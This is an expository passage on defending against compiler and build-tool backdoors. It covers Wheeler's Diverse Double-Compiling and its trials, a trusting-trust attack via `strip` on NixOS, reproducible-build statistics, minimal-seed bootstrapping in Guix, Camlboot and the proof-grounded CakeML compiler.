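The two stages give the same results in both columns because neither uses the executable under test, so it cannot insert anything. The mismatch appears only in the final comparison. In this case, comparing file sizes would be enough to detect it. A more careful attacker might match the file size, but a backdoored executable would still differ in at least one bit.

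DDC would also catch the hypothetical compiler whose value of PI was 3.15. If T has the right value, it passes 3.14159 to stage 1, which passes it to stage 2, while the compiler under test still contains 3.15.

### What Wheeler proved

Wheeler's dissertation contains three proofs in first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics. The automatic prover Prover9 found them, and a separate program, Ivy, checked each step. Ivy has a soundness proof in another prover, ACL2.

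The main theorem: *if stage2 = cA, then cA exactly corresponds to sA.*

"Exactly corresponds" means that the executable does what the source specifies, with nothing added, missing or different. The proof comes down to four steps:

1. By assumption, cT translates sP accurately.
2. By assumption, an accurate translation of sP is a compiler that translates sA accurately. stage1 is therefore such a compiler.
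3. By definition, an accurate translation of a source corresponds to that source. stage2 therefore corresponds to sA.
4. If cA is identical to stage2, then cA corresponds to sA too.

This short argument depends almost entirely on its two assumptions. Neither concerns where cA came from, so the tester need not trust the supplier.

A second theorem covers the case where nobody has tampered with anything. If the supplier's account is true and the parent compiler behaves predictably, then stage2 and cA must be identical. Without this result, DDC might be sound but useless, because clean compilers might never pass. The theorem also implies that a mismatch means at least one of its nine assumptions is false, though finding out which one can take a long time. A mismatch does not prove that cA misbehaves, since someone could have added unused bytes to the end of a clean executable.

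The second theorem assumes that cP corresponds to sP. The third proof derives this from the assumption that the grandparent compiler translated sP accurately. Wheeler originally expected to need one proof, but realised he needed three when he tried to write everything down formally.

He also used a companion program, Mace4, to confirm that the assumptions of each proof do not contradict one another. For each proof, Mace4 found a small mathematical structure in which all the assumptions hold. These structures are trivial, in that the same object represents every compiler and every source text, and they do not show whether the assumptions are true of real compilers.

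### The assumptions in practice

The compiler that sP describes must be *deterministic* when it compiles sA, which means that it always produces the same output from the same input, whichever compiler built it and whichever machine it runs on. Many things can make the output vary, including timestamps, random numbers and the order in which parallel tasks finish. Some Java compilers sort part of their output by memory addresses, which can change from run to run. GCC sometimes uses random numbers, but users can fix the starting value to get the same sequence every time. cT does not have to be deterministic, because only the behaviour of stage1 matters.

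cT must also give every construct in sP the meaning that sP relies on. This may be more than the official language standard guarantees, because compiler writers often use extensions or depend on details that the standard leaves open. It may also be much less, because cT can lack any feature that sP does not use. If cT cannot handle some construct, the tester can rewrite that part of the source first, but the rewriting then counts as part of cT and needs the same trust.

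Finally, cT must not contain a trigger that recognises sP and a payload that alters the result. The same applies to the operating systems on which the two compilations run and to the program that compares the files. The tester also needs a reliable way to obtain cA and the sources. Wheeler calls something "trusted" when the tester has good reason to believe it contains no triggers or payloads that would affect DDC.

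The technique does not require cT to be free of faults, because cT has to compile only one program correctly. It can be slow, fail on other programs, or even contain a backdoor aimed at some other compiler.

A fault that affects sP will usually cause a mismatch. A mismatch wastes the tester's time but does not let a corrupted compiler pass. A corrupted cA would pass only if the fault reproduced in stage2 exactly the change that the attacker made to cA.

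### Trials on Tiny C, Lisp and GCC

The 2005 trial used Fabrice Bellard's Tiny C Compiler, or tcc. Wheeler compiled an early version of tcc with GCC, used that to build the next version, and so on up to version 0.9.22, which served as the suspect compiler. GCC also served as cT. The comparison covered two files, the compiler itself and a small library that it copies into some of the programs it builds.

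The library's usual file format contains timestamps, so he compared an earlier form of the file that has none. The first attempt still produced a mismatch, which he eventually traced to two faults in tcc.

One fault concerned small constants. The processor can store a constant between −128 and 127 in one byte instead of four, and tcc wrongly compiled the test in its own source for whether a constant is small enough. As a result, a copy of tcc built by tcc used the 6-byte form of certain instructions where a copy built by GCC used the 3-byte form. Both forms do the same thing, so the fault was easy to overlook. But GCC had built stage1 and tcc had built the parent of the suspect compiler, so stage1 and the parent produced different output. Wheeler tracked down the fault before discovering that it was already on tcc's to-do list.

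The other fault was that when tcc stored the number zero in one format, it reserved 12 bytes but filled only 10, so the last two contained whatever was already in memory. Once Wheeler changed tcc's source to avoid both faults, the files matched exactly.

This trial showed that the procedure can work and that it is sensitive to very small faults. It is not good evidence that tcc was clean, because both routes began with GCC, and a backdoor in GCC that targeted tcc could have reached both files.

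The second trial used a compiler with a known backdoor. Wolfgang Goerigk had written two small Lisp compilers, one clean and one corrupted, for his work on why verifying a compiler's source is not enough. Wheeler adapted them to run under a standard Lisp system, which he also used as cT. Both compilers translated a factorial program into the same code, and both reproduced themselves from the clean source. But when he gave them a program that should return "This is the CORRECT login", the corrupted compiler produced one that returned "This is the INCORRECT login".

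stage2 matched the clean executable and differed from the corrupted one. The clean executable is about 60 lines long and the corrupted one about 330. The extra lines include copies of the clean compiler's source, which the corrupted compiler compares with its input to recognise when it is compiling itself. They also include the false login message, so anyone who read the differences would immediately suspect an attack. This was an unusually easy case, because these executables run on a simulated machine and are fairly readable. In ordinary machine code, the tester would see that the files differed but might struggle to work out why.

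The third trial tested whether DDC could handle a large compiler. Wheeler's colleague Aaron Hatcher first tried to reproduce the copy of GCC that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution. He failed, even with help from an engineer at Red Hat, because Fedora had not recorded enough detail about how it built the compiler. Wheeler therefore built a new executable from the source of GCC 3.0.4 and tested that. For cT he used icc, Intel's commercial compiler. He used an old version of GCC because icc rejected the source of the newer versions he tried.

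He tested only GCC's C compiler, which consists of seven files totaling about 7.9 million bytes. The largest, the compiler proper, takes up 6.2 million. He trusted the assembler, the linker, the standard C library and the operating system without testing them.

Some of the obstacles were minor. GCC's executable contained the name of its build directory, so both routes had to use the same directory name. The build scripts also used an outdated form of a standard Unix command.

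A more serious problem took a long time to find. The second round of GCC's build was supposed to recompile everything, but it reused one library, libiberty, from the first round. Each finished compiler therefore contained some code generated by the compiler that had started the build, which was icc in one route and another version of GCC in the other. After Wheeler changed the build to recompile the library, all seven files matched bit for bit.

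The two routes were more independent than in the tcc trial. Intel developed icc and would have risked a lawsuit by copying much of GCC's code into a proprietary product. The result shows that DDC works on a compiler of industrial size. But Wheeler built the GCC executable himself for the experiment, so he did not check any copy that other people were using.

### What a match leaves open

A match lets people rely on the source to show what the compiler does, but they still have to read it. In 2016, programmers found that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding usage-reporting code to their programs. Wheeler points out that DDC would not typically detect such code. An attacker can also write malicious source that looks innocent. In 2003, someone tried to slip a backdoor into the Linux kernel with a line that had "=" where a reader would expect "==".

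The tester must also read the parent's source because of what Wheeler calls a "pop-up" attack. Suppose an attacker adds a self-copying backdoor to s₂, the source of version 2, and removes it from s₃, the source of version 3. When the version 2 executable builds version 3, it passes on the backdoor even though s₃ is clean.

Suppose the tester runs DDC on version 3 with s₂ as the parent's source. Because s₂ contains the backdoor, stage1 will contain it too and will pass it on to stage2, which will match the corrupted version 3 exactly. This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the parent's source describes a compiler that translates s₃ accurately, and s₂ does not.

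If the supplier had instead compiled version 3 with itself before releasing it, the tester could use s₃ as the parent's source. The comparison would then reveal the backdoor, because stage2 would be clean. Wheeler recommends running DDC on every release, or at least at unpredictable intervals.

A corrupted operating system could also present a clean file for comparison while running a different one. To guard against this, the tester can shut the machine down and read its disk from another computer. If they have the operating system's source, they can instead treat the operating system as part of the compiler and rebuild both.

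DDC can in principle be applied to processors, but it is harder to apply there because there is no simple way to tell whether two chips are identical. Chips have small random defects, and manufacturers often keep details of a chip's layout secret, even from its designers.

Both routes could also contain the same fault. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had different programmers implement the same specification in an experiment. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. A member of Wheeler's dissertation committee asked how this affected DDC.

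Wheeler replied that Knight and Leveson had tested their programs on a million inputs, whereas DDC uses only sP and sA. More importantly, nobody writes a self-copying backdoor by accident, so two separate teams will not both produce one through similar mistakes.

This answer is good for deliberate backdoors but weaker for ordinary errors, because two teams could easily misread the same difficult passage in a language standard. If the compiler under test and cT had both taken the value 3.15 for PI from the same faulty table, the files would match. Wheeler accepts that DDC can miss such a shared fault, but says its purpose is to detect attacks, not to prove compilers correct.

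### Independence and the regress of trust

The tester also needs a reason to trust cT. They could apply DDC to cT with a third compiler, but would then need a reason to trust that one. Wheeler acknowledges that this process either stops at a compiler the tester trusts on other grounds or becomes circular. He writes that a pass is "not a mathematical proof, but more like a legal one" unless someone has proved cT and its environment correct.

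DDC makes the attacker's task much harder because corrupting one compiler is no longer enough. The attacker must also corrupt cT in a way that has exactly the same effect on the result, usually without knowing which compiler the tester will use. The tester can choose cT after the attack has taken place, repeat the test with several compilers, or write a new one and keep it secret.

To be safe from detection, an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler that a tester might plausibly choose for the check. Testers might also check those compilers against one another, so each would need a trigger for itself and one for each of the others. With ten compilers, that makes ten triggers in each, or a hundred in total.

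Trusting cT alone to build every new release would therefore be a mistake, because the attacker would again need to corrupt only one compiler.

The strength of this argument depends on how independent the compilers are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester examines a backdoored compiler, and that any given choice of cT has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a payload that hides the backdoor. If the tester uses three compilers and the chances are independent, all three tests will miss the backdoor only 1 time in a million. But if the three compilers would all get the payload from the same shared library, either all of them have it or none do, and the chance of missing the backdoor is still 1 in 100, the same as with one test.

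Wheeler suggests several ways to make the routes more independent:

- **A separate implementation.** Ideally, cT shares no code with the suspect compiler, and no version of the suspect compiler has ever built it.
- **An older compiler.** An attacker could hardly have written a trigger for a compiler that did not yet exist. The tester should use the original disks or compare several independent copies, because someone could have altered a copy since.
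- **A different machine.** A different processor and operating system protect against backdoors that work on only one kind of system.
- **Altered source.** The tester can paraphrase sP before the first compilation, much as Draper suggested in 1984.

He does not try to calculate how much any of these helps. The tester has to judge this from what they know of each tool's history, and the evidence is stronger the less the tools have in common.

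Most compiler users will never run this test themselves. Wheeler proposes that government agencies or other organisations run it and publish a digital fingerprint of each executable that passes. Users could then check their own copies against the published fingerprints, and anyone who distrusted one organisation could look for another or repeat the test.

### Later uses

Wheeler's web page lists later work on DDC. In 2018 Yrjan Skrimstad of the University of Oslo built a trusting-trust attack for the Go language and detected it with DDC, starting from three different compilers instead of two. For his 2023 master's thesis at KTH in Sweden, Niklas Rosencrantz planted a compiler backdoor for a hypothetical theft of Bitcoin and used DDC to look for it.

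Other programmers have made DDC easier to use without having attacks in mind. Christophe Rhodes has worked on making SBCL, a Lisp compiler, come out bit-for-bit identical whichever Lisp system builds it. DDC needs this property, but Rhodes wanted it because hidden differences between builds can cause bugs that are hard to trace. One difficulty was that Lisp's functions for combining sets return the items in no fixed order, so the builds had to sort them.

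GNU Mes includes a small C compiler that is a starting point for building other software, so a backdoor in it could spread very widely. Its developers checked the compiler with DDC by building it on three Linux distributions (Guix, Nix and Debian) with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc as well. Every build produced the same executable, bit for bit. Wheeler believes this was the first public use of DDC on an executable outside his own work.

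Wheeler welcomes the result but thinks it increases confidence only to a limited extent. Three of the builds relied on GCC, and the three distributions shared many components, including the Linux kernel and the standard C library, though in different versions. A backdoor that had been in GCC for long enough could have affected all three. The build with tcc is potentially better evidence because tcc is a separate compiler, but Wheeler found few details of that build, and whoever compiled that copy of tcc quite possibly used GCC.

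## An attack through an ordinary build tool, and the answer of a tiny seed

Wheeler's GCC trial tested the C compiler but trusted the assembler, the linker and the operating system. A build uses dozens of such helper programs. David Maynor suggested in a 2004 conference talk that an attacker might exploit one of them, but he did not build such an attack. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, built one around `strip`, a small tool that neither reads source code nor compiles anything. It shrinks finished executables by removing information they do not need to run, such as function names.

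The attack targeted NixOS, a Linux distribution assembled from thousands of separately written packages. Each package has a recipe that states where its source comes from and how to build it. Unless the recipe opts out, the build ends by running `strip` on the new executables. A corrupt `strip` can therefore reach programs written in any language, whereas a corrupt C compiler affects only the programs it compiles.

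NixOS starts from a bootstrap seed of about twenty prebuilt programs, including a C compiler, a shell and `strip`. The build uses them to make new copies of the same tools from source, then rebuilds some of those tools with the new copies. The seed can still affect the finished tools, even though they do not refer to any file in it.

In the study, the attacker can replace one program in the seed but cannot change any source code or recipe. A real attacker might break into the machine that publishes the seed, or persuade the maintainers to accept a doctored update. NixOS developers have discussed this risk in a forum thread titled *Bootstrap-files updates amplifiy exploit of any package into exploit of every package*, where one of them points out that the seed files are the only executables exempt from a setting that otherwise rejects anything not built from source.

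### How one copy infects the next

The seed contains a tampered copy of `strip`, strip₀. The build compiles the clean source of `strip` into a clean executable, strip₁. It then runs strip₀ on the new executables as usual, including strip₁. strip₀ adds its hidden code to strip₁ before doing its normal work. At a later stage, strip₁ does the same to strip₂, and so on up to the copy used to build the rest of the distribution.

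When an infected program starts, the hidden code runs first and then hands control to the genuine program, which behaves normally. If the running program is called `strip`, the hidden code also copies itself into the files that `strip` is about to process. It does nothing visible while a package is being built, so it cannot make a test fail.

Thompson's triggers had to match exact lines in future source code. The hidden code in `strip` does not read source code, so the developers could rewrite the whole program without stopping the infection. The hidden code also does not need a quine, because running machine code can copy its own bytes.

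Malka and colleagues give three conditions that a tool must meet to carry an attack like this:

1. People rely on a ready-made copy of the tool before they build it from source.
2. An earlier copy of the tool alters a newly built copy.
3. The altered copy goes on to do the same job in later builds.

They call the path from one copy to the next the *successor edge*. A self-hosting compiler has one because it compiles the next compiler, and `strip` has one because it strips the next `strip`.

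The study then searched nearly forty tools that the standard NixOS build steps call by name for others that meet the conditions. One that does is `patchelf`, which changes where a finished program looks for its libraries. The copying tools `cp` and `install` could plausibly carry the attack, but only where a package uses them to put new executables in place. The study rules out tools such as `make`, `sed` and `tar` because they do not normally rewrite finished executables.

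This probably understates the danger. A tampered `make` could go beyond its usual work and alter the new executables, because it runs while they are in directories it can write to. The conditions are most useful for finding tools where an attack would look like normal behaviour, such as `strip`, which everyone expects to change the files it is given.

### The trial on NixOS

To see how far the infection would spread, Malka and colleagues put their tampered `strip` in the seed and built the NixOS graphical installer. The installer and its dependencies all built successfully. They came to 1,199 package outputs, containing 3,799 executables that a user can run.

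Each infected program was supposed to print "You've been pwned!" before starting normally. Of the 3,791 programs that the researchers could start from a command line, 3,790 printed the message. These included the standard shell, the version-control program Git, `sudo` (which gives users administrator powers) and programs in Rust, Go and Python. The exception was Firefox, whose recipe turns off stripping.

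The researchers also ran the distribution's own tests for the installer, which start a complete virtual machine, use its graphical applications and install NixOS from scratch. No test failed, because the tests check whether programs work, and the infected programs still worked.

The printed message stands in for whatever an attacker might want to do, such as stealing passwords. It also makes the prototype easy to notice. A careful attacker would infect only new copies of `strip` and wait, perhaps for years, until the infection reached a particular target.

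The trial covered a single run of the bootstrap, so it does not directly show how long an infection would last. NixOS starts each run from its stored seed, so the infection would return for as long as the tampered seed stayed in use. If the maintainers used infected tools to make a replacement seed, the new one would probably be infected too. Other distributions may be safe from this version of the attack, because their bootstrap procedures differ and may not run `strip` by default.

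### Would comparing builds reveal it?

Malka and colleagues argue that DDC and reproducible builds would both miss the attack. DDC replaces the compiler, but if the tester works on an infected system, the same tampered `strip` processes the results of both routes. Write strip\* for the tampered tool. In the notation used earlier for DDC, the two files to compare are:

- the supplier's: strip\*(compile(sA, cP))
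- the tester's: strip\*(compile(sA, stage1))

If neither compiler has a backdoor, the parts inside the outer brackets are identical. Applying the same compromised tool to both gives two identical infected files, so the test passes.

This does not contradict Wheeler's theorem, which assumes that nothing in the tester's environment interferes with the result. Wheeler had also answered a more general objection in November 2009, in a thread titled *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* on a mailing list for secure programming. Gadi Evron had objected that the problem extends far beyond compilers and that everyone eventually has to take something on blind faith. Wheeler replied that "compiler" can be defined to include anything usually counted as its environment, even the entire operating system. The tester then needs the source of all those components, a separate trusted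 compiler that can handle it, and enough time to make everything work. If the files match, the tester has checked all of the components at once.

He disagreed that the remaining faith was blind, because people can first check their components against a separate set. Evron was not convinced, because the tester still has to trust the second set.

Wheeler's wider definition does deal with `strip`. If the tester carries out the second route on another system, with a clean copy of the same version of `strip`, the resulting file is strip(compile(sA, stage1)). That file lacks the hidden code, so the comparison fails and exposes the attack. Malka and colleagues are therefore right about DDC as Wheeler applied it to GCC, but they have not found a limit of the method itself. Their attack shows that testers need to replace more programs than they probably realised, including `strip`, which few people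 would have suspected could corrupt a compiler.

Reproducible builds have a similar gap. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) quotes the Reproducible Builds project's definition, under which a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate identical files. The build environment includes the seed, so if the seed contains a tampered `strip`, every rebuild will still match, just as it would with a corrupt compiler.

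### How much software people can reproduce

Reproducible builds can still detect tampering on one build machine or after the build, and DDC requires deterministic compilers. Holger Levsen, who has worked on reproducible builds for Debian since 2014, ranks timestamps first among the usual obstacles to reproducibility, followed by the names of build directories.

Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, made reproducibility a requirement in May 2026. In *bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". The software that admits packages to the next release now blocks new packages that cannot be reproduced and existing ones that have stopped being reproducible. Gevers added in a follow-up that there would be exceptions. Packages that were already unreproducible can also stay for now.

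Most of Debian already meets the standard. Levsen reports that independent rebuilds for the coming release, forky, matched 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors and 98.3% of those that work on any processor. These rebuilds copy the original build environment as closely as possible. Reproducible Builds runs separate tests that look for conditions that can change the output. In those tests, 95.4% of forky's packages for PC processors came out the same, 3.3% came out different, and most of the rest failed to build.

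The situation is much worse for Python packages, which many AI programs use. The July report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes how Jens Dietrich and colleagues ran two automatic rebuilding tools on 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. Only 15.4% of the packages rebuilt by one tool, and 19.1% of those rebuilt by the other, were identical to the published files. The group also wrote a program that recognises certain harmless differences, and used it to show that 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds from equivalent source were equivalent to the published packages. This is a weaker guarantee than identical files, because one must also trust the rules for deciding which differences are harmless.

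Builds can also stop being reproducible over time. The same report covers a study of F-Droid, a collection of open-source Android apps, in which Denise Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had all been reproducible when F-Droid published them. They rebuilt 83%, and 94% of those still matched, so about 78% of the total were still reproducible. Most failures happened because something the app needed was no longer available.

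### Real attacks on build systems

Attackers have targeted build systems many times, but seldom in Thompson's way. In his attack, the malicious code returns even when somebody rebuilds the program from clean source.

SolarWinds' network-management software was backdoored in an attack discovered in 2020, but the backdoored product did not infect later builds of itself. The attackers had placed a program called Sunspot on the company's build system. Malka and colleagues explain that Sunspot waited for the compiler to start and then changed a source file during the build, so customers received a backdoor that was not in the company's stored source. Another build on the same machine would have contained the backdoor again, but a build on a clean machine would not, and comparing the two would have exposed the difference.

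The xz backdoor, discovered in 2024 in a compression library that most Linux systems use, would have passed that comparison. The attacker hid the harmful code in files that appeared to be test data, and the build scripts in the official release activated it. Anyone who rebuilt the library from that release would get the same backdoor, even if the build was fully reproducible. Rebuilding from clean source would remove it, but people believed the release was clean.

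One useful check is to compare a release with the project's public history. Yan Li and colleagues, whose work also appears in the July report, wrote a tool to find the exact point in that history from which a Python release came, and tried it on 2,984 packages. The usual method, which relies on version labels, failed for about 15% of them. Checking those by hand would have meant looking through more than 10 million recorded changes, and the tool reduced this to fewer than 65,000.

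Like Thompson's backdoor, the Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 copied itself. It spread through npm, a large collection of JavaScript packages, by stealing package maintainers' passwords and keys and using them to publish infected versions of their other packages. But the malicious code was in the published source, where reviewers could see it, and rebuilding from the original source would have removed it.

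Win32.Induc, the Delphi virus, is the closest case. It replaced a precompiled library file in a developer's Delphi installation, and the programs compiled there then contained the virus. Their source was clean, so reviewing it or rebuilding the programs did not help. When another Delphi user ran one of the programs, the virus infected that user's installation too.

Induc therefore survived a rebuild from clean source, at least if the rebuild used the infected tools, though installing a clean copy of Delphi would remove it. Unlike Thompson's backdoor, it did not need a compiler to compile its own successor. It spread because developers ran one another's programs, so it could infect a new version of Delphi only after installation.

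Courant and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they did not know whether anyone had ever used Thompson's attack in practice. That is only weak evidence that the attack is rare, because a well-made backdoor would leave little to find. Still, all the attackers described here chose easier methods.

### Starting from 357 bytes

An attack like the one on `strip` depends on tampering with a ready-made copy of the program. If builders can make the first `strip` from source, using tools they also made from source, there is no such copy to tamper with. Since 2016, the Bootstrappable Builds project has been trying to replace ready-made programs with chains of source code that start from almost nothing.

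Guix has gone furthest with its *full-source bootstrap*. *Reduced Binary Seed Bootstrap* (2018) describes the first reduction of its original seed, which was about 250 MB, and GNU Guix's manual records a later reduction to about 60 MB. Nieuwenhuizen (2021), in *wip-full-source-bootstrap*, announced a first working chain from a 357-byte program to GNU Hello, which prints a greeting. The project adopted the method two years later, and GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) reports that more than 22,000 packages trace back to the 357-byte program.

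The program is called hex0. It reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, the usual shorthand for the value of a byte, and writes the corresponding bytes to a file. It ignores comments. For example, a line in its source might contain the digits 58, followed by a comment that this is the processor's instruction for taking a value off a stack. hex0 turns that line into one byte with the hexadecimal value 58.

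Its own source has the same form, so each pair of digits corresponds to one byte of the executable. A person can check all 357 bytes against the source by hand and look up each instruction in the processor's manual. No compiler is needed to turn the source into the executable. GNU Guix's manual therefore treats the bytes as source, which seems fair for a program this small.

Each tool in the chain is just capable enough to build the next:

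| Stage | What it adds |
|---|---|
| hex0 | Turns hexadecimal digits into bytes |
| hex1 and hex2 | Let programmers name places in a program instead of working out addresses by hand |
| M0 | Lets programmers use names for instructions |
| cc_x86 and M2-Planet | Compile small subsets of C |
| GNU Mes | Runs programs in Scheme, a simple programming language, and includes a C compiler in Scheme |
| Tiny C | Compiles enough of C to build old versions of standard tools |
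| GCC 2.95.3 | Builds later versions of GCC |
| GCC 4.9.4 | Leads to the modern tools that build the rest of Guix |

Readability improves most at M2-Planet. Before that, reviewers have to follow machine instructions, though not very many. M2-Planet can compile the Scheme interpreter in GNU Mes, which is about 5,000 lines of simple C.

The chain passes through old compilers because newer ones need more software to build. Since version 4.8, released in 2013, building GCC has required a compiler for C++, a much larger language than C. Five years later, building the GNU C library began to require Python. Both changes made the projects easier to maintain but removed a direct way to build them from simple tools.

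This causes particular trouble on new processors. GCC 2.95.3 is older than the RISC-V processor design and cannot produce code for it. The first version with RISC-V support that the Guix developers could find needs a C++ compiler to build it. Ekaitz Zarraga therefore added RISC-V support to Tiny C and to GCC 4.6.5, an older version that a C compiler can build. Bootstrapping can require new work on software that its developers stopped maintaining long ago.

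### What the chain still relies on

Guix needs a ready-made copy of Guile, a Scheme system, to run the 357-byte program and carry out the first builds. At about 25 MiB, this "driver" is more than 70,000 times the size of the seed. The early builds also use Gash, a replacement for the usual command shell, and Gash depends on the same copy of Guile. For now, Guix's developers take this copy for granted, and they want to remove Gash's dependence on it next.

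The driver starts the programs that translate the compilers' code but does not translate that code itself, so it is not an ancestor of the compilers in the way that hex0 is. A tampered driver could still in principle change a file between two stages, much as the tampered `strip` does, and nobody can read 25 MiB of machine code to rule this out.

Some people think the name "full-source bootstrap" is misleading for this reason. In a 2023 exchange on the Reproducible Builds mailing list, Vagrant Cascadian defended the name, saying that the chain builds a C toolchain without starting from one. ahojlm (2023), in *GNU Mes 0.25 released*, replied that "full-source" ought to mean that the build depends on nothing but source. ahojlm has the better argument on the ordinary meaning of the words, but Cascadian accurately describes what Guix achieved, which was to remove every ready-made compiler from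 the chain that builds its packages.

Guix also needs a running Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls every file a build reads or writes. A separate project, live-bootstrap, can start without one. Its seed boots the machine and builds a very small kernel written in the same hexadecimal form as hex0. That kernel runs the first compilers, which eventually build a larger kernel called Fiwix, and Fiwix runs the build until Linux can replace it. *Verifying and documenting live-bootstrap*, an outside effort, publishes diagrams and lists of the sources and processes so that others can review the steps.

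NixOS has moved the same way. In NixOS's *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (2026), a developers' chat room, contributors celebrated a January 2026 change that removed the archives of ready-made tools on some platforms. One listed what builds still needed besides source: x86-compatible hardware with its firmware, a running Linux kernel, a program that carries out Nix builds, and the tiny seed. The version of NixOS in the `strip` study still used the larger seed. With the tiny seed, there is no ready-made `strip` to replace, so an attacker would have to tamper with something on that list instead.

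None of these projects can build its own processor from source. A corrupt processor could alter the result at any stage, including while someone inspects the seed. Using several kinds of processor would make such an attack harder, but Guix's chain worked only on x86 machines when the project announced it.

A small seed also leaves a great deal of source code to read, including many old versions of large programs. An attacker can put a backdoor in that code, and it may be no easier to find. A contributor to the NixOS forum thread made this point about xz, but added that once somebody finds malicious source, nobody can deny what it is. Changes to source code also leave a record that many people can examine, which is rarely true of changes to a ready-made executable.

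### A slow OCaml compiler as a check on the real one

Bootstrapping a high-level language from old software can become very elaborate. To build Java, Guix begins with Jikes, an early Java compiler written in C++, and uses it to build version 0.93 of the Java library, the last version that Jikes can compile. Guix then uses both to build a particular old version of JamVM, a program that runs Java code. Attempts to find such a path for Haskell's main compiler had failed when Courant and colleagues reviewed them in 2022.

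They chose to write new software for OCaml instead. Porting the whole OCaml compiler to another language would have taken far too long, but a bootstrap compiler can be slow and incomplete as long as it handles one program, the real compiler. Their project, Camlboot, has two parts:

- An interpreter that can run the real OCaml compiler directly from its source. It is written in a small part of OCaml that they call MiniML.
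- A compiler for MiniML, written in Scheme.

The Scheme program compiles the interpreter, which then runs the source of the real OCaml compiler so that the compiler can compile itself. The process never uses a ready-made OCaml compiler.

The two-part design saved a lot of work. The interpreter could use convenient features of OCaml, and the Scheme compiler had to support only the few features that the interpreter used. Courant and colleagues could also leave out the checks OCaml makes for certain errors before running a program, because those checks do not affect the result of running a correct program. The final version took about two months of one person's time.

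In one measurement, the real compiler ran 27,500 times faster as an ordinary executable than under Camlboot's interpreter. The whole process still finished in under four hours on a developer's machine, compared with under two minutes for a normal build. The extra time hardly matters for a check that somebody may run once per release.

Courant and colleagues used Camlboot as the independent compiler in DDC, although it is impractical for everyday programming and the OCaml developers had no reason to replace their own ready-made compiler with it. They built OCaml 4.07.1 through Camlboot, used the result to compile the same source again, and found the output identical to the executable that the OCaml developers distribute.

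This result is stronger than Wheeler's GCC trial in one respect, because it tested a compiler that other people were using. The second route was also unusually independent, since its central parts were written from scratch for the purpose. But both routes used a C program to run OCaml's intermediate code, so both depended on the tools that had built that program. A tampered C compiler or `strip` could still have affected both routes equally. Courant and colleagues published a Guix recipe for repeating the process, so a tester can combine the two defences by building those C tools up from the 357-byte seed.

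As with any match in DDC, the result does not show that the compiler's source is correct.

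## CakeML: a compiler proved correct and then compiled by itself

DDC can show that a compiler's executable matches its source, but if the source is faulty, the executable will be too. Programmers can address faults in the source by proving a *compiler correctness theorem*, which states that compiled code behaves only as its source program allows. On its own, such a proof has the opposite weakness, because it covers the compiler's source but not the executable that people run.

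### A correct source with a corrupt executable

In *Compiler Verification Revisited* (2000), Goerigk proved that this weakness is real. The proof uses the ACL2 prover and the small Lisp compilers that Wheeler later adapted for his second trial.

*Formal Compiler Verification with ACL2* (Würthinger, 2006) goes through the example in detail. The clean compiler consists of six short functions that turn Lisp programs into instructions for a simple imaginary machine. Its correctness theorem is that if a source program is well formed and its compiled version produces a result, running the source program directly gives the same result. The proof needed more than 100 smaller theorems and is more complicated than the compiler.

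The corrupt executable e\* works like Thompson's. It mistranslates one program, such as `login`, and reproduces itself when it compiles the clean compiler's proved source, so it passes the usual test of recompiling itself. The proof is correct but does not apply to e\*, because e\* is not a translation of the proved source.

Goerigk and Langmaack (2001) point out in *Will Informatics be able to Justify the Construction of Large Computer Based Systems?* that e\* must mistranslate the compiler's own source. If e\* translated it properly, the result would be a correct compiler and the corruption would end there. To do damage, the attacker needs e\* to mistranslate only one other program. A tester would have to pick one of those two programs out of an unlimited number and know what the correct output looks like.

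Compiler writers who want a full guarantee must specify which machine code counts as a correct translation, write a compiler that meets the specification, and turn that compiler into machine code without introducing a fault. Researchers had worked on the first two tasks since the 1960s, but Goerigk and Langmaack found no convincing method for the third.

Their own method was to have people read the code. Their compiler translated programs through three intermediate languages, each close enough to the one before that an engineer could compare the two texts side by side. A function that computes x·y + 3 became more than seventy bytes of machine code, too much to sensibly check in one go, but a patient reader could check the translation in four small steps. They did not want to leave the comparison to a program, because that program would also have to be compiled.

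In 2005 Wheeler thought that proofs reaching down to the executable were difficult even for simple languages.

### Compiling the compiler inside a prover

*CakeML* (Kumar, Myreen and colleagues, 2014) closed the gap for a much larger language without anyone reading machine code by hand. CakeML is based on Standard ML, a descendant of the language that Milner's group designed for the LCF prover. Its developers work in HOL4, a later version of the HOL prover, which follows LCF's small-kernel design.

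In HOL4's logic, programmers can define a function by writing equations. For example, these two define the factorial:

- fac 0 = 1
- fac (n + 1) = (n + 1) × fac n

The developers wrote their whole compiler in this way, as a function, *compile*, that takes a program as input and gives machine code as output. The function is a mathematical object, like the factorial, and a computer can't run it yet, but people can prove things about it without compiling it. HOL4 can also work out its value for any given input by using the equations to replace one expression with an equal one until only the answer is left. Each replacement is an inference made through HOL4's kernel, so the result is a theorem.

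Kumar (2016), in *Self-compilation and self-verification*, calls the method *proof-grounded bootstrapping* and explains it as a combination of three theorems. Write s for the compiler's source in the CakeML language and e for the machine code of the finished compiler. In simplified form, the argument is:

1. For every valid program p, compile(p) implements p.
2. s implements compile.
3. compile(s) = e.
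4. compile(s) implements s, from line 1 with s in place of p.
5. e implements s, from lines 3 and 4.
6. e implements compile, from lines 2 and 5.

Line 1 is the correctness theorem. The developers proved it by hand with HOL4's help, and it took most of the work.

Line 2 is what Kumar calls the certificate theorem. It is needed because compile is a set of equations in logic, whereas s is program text. A tool translates the equations into CakeML source that looks much like them and proves that this source computes the same function. Users do not have to trust the tool, because it produces a new proof for each translation and HOL4 would not accept the proof if the tool had made a mistake. The tool produced 247 declarations for the core of the compiler.

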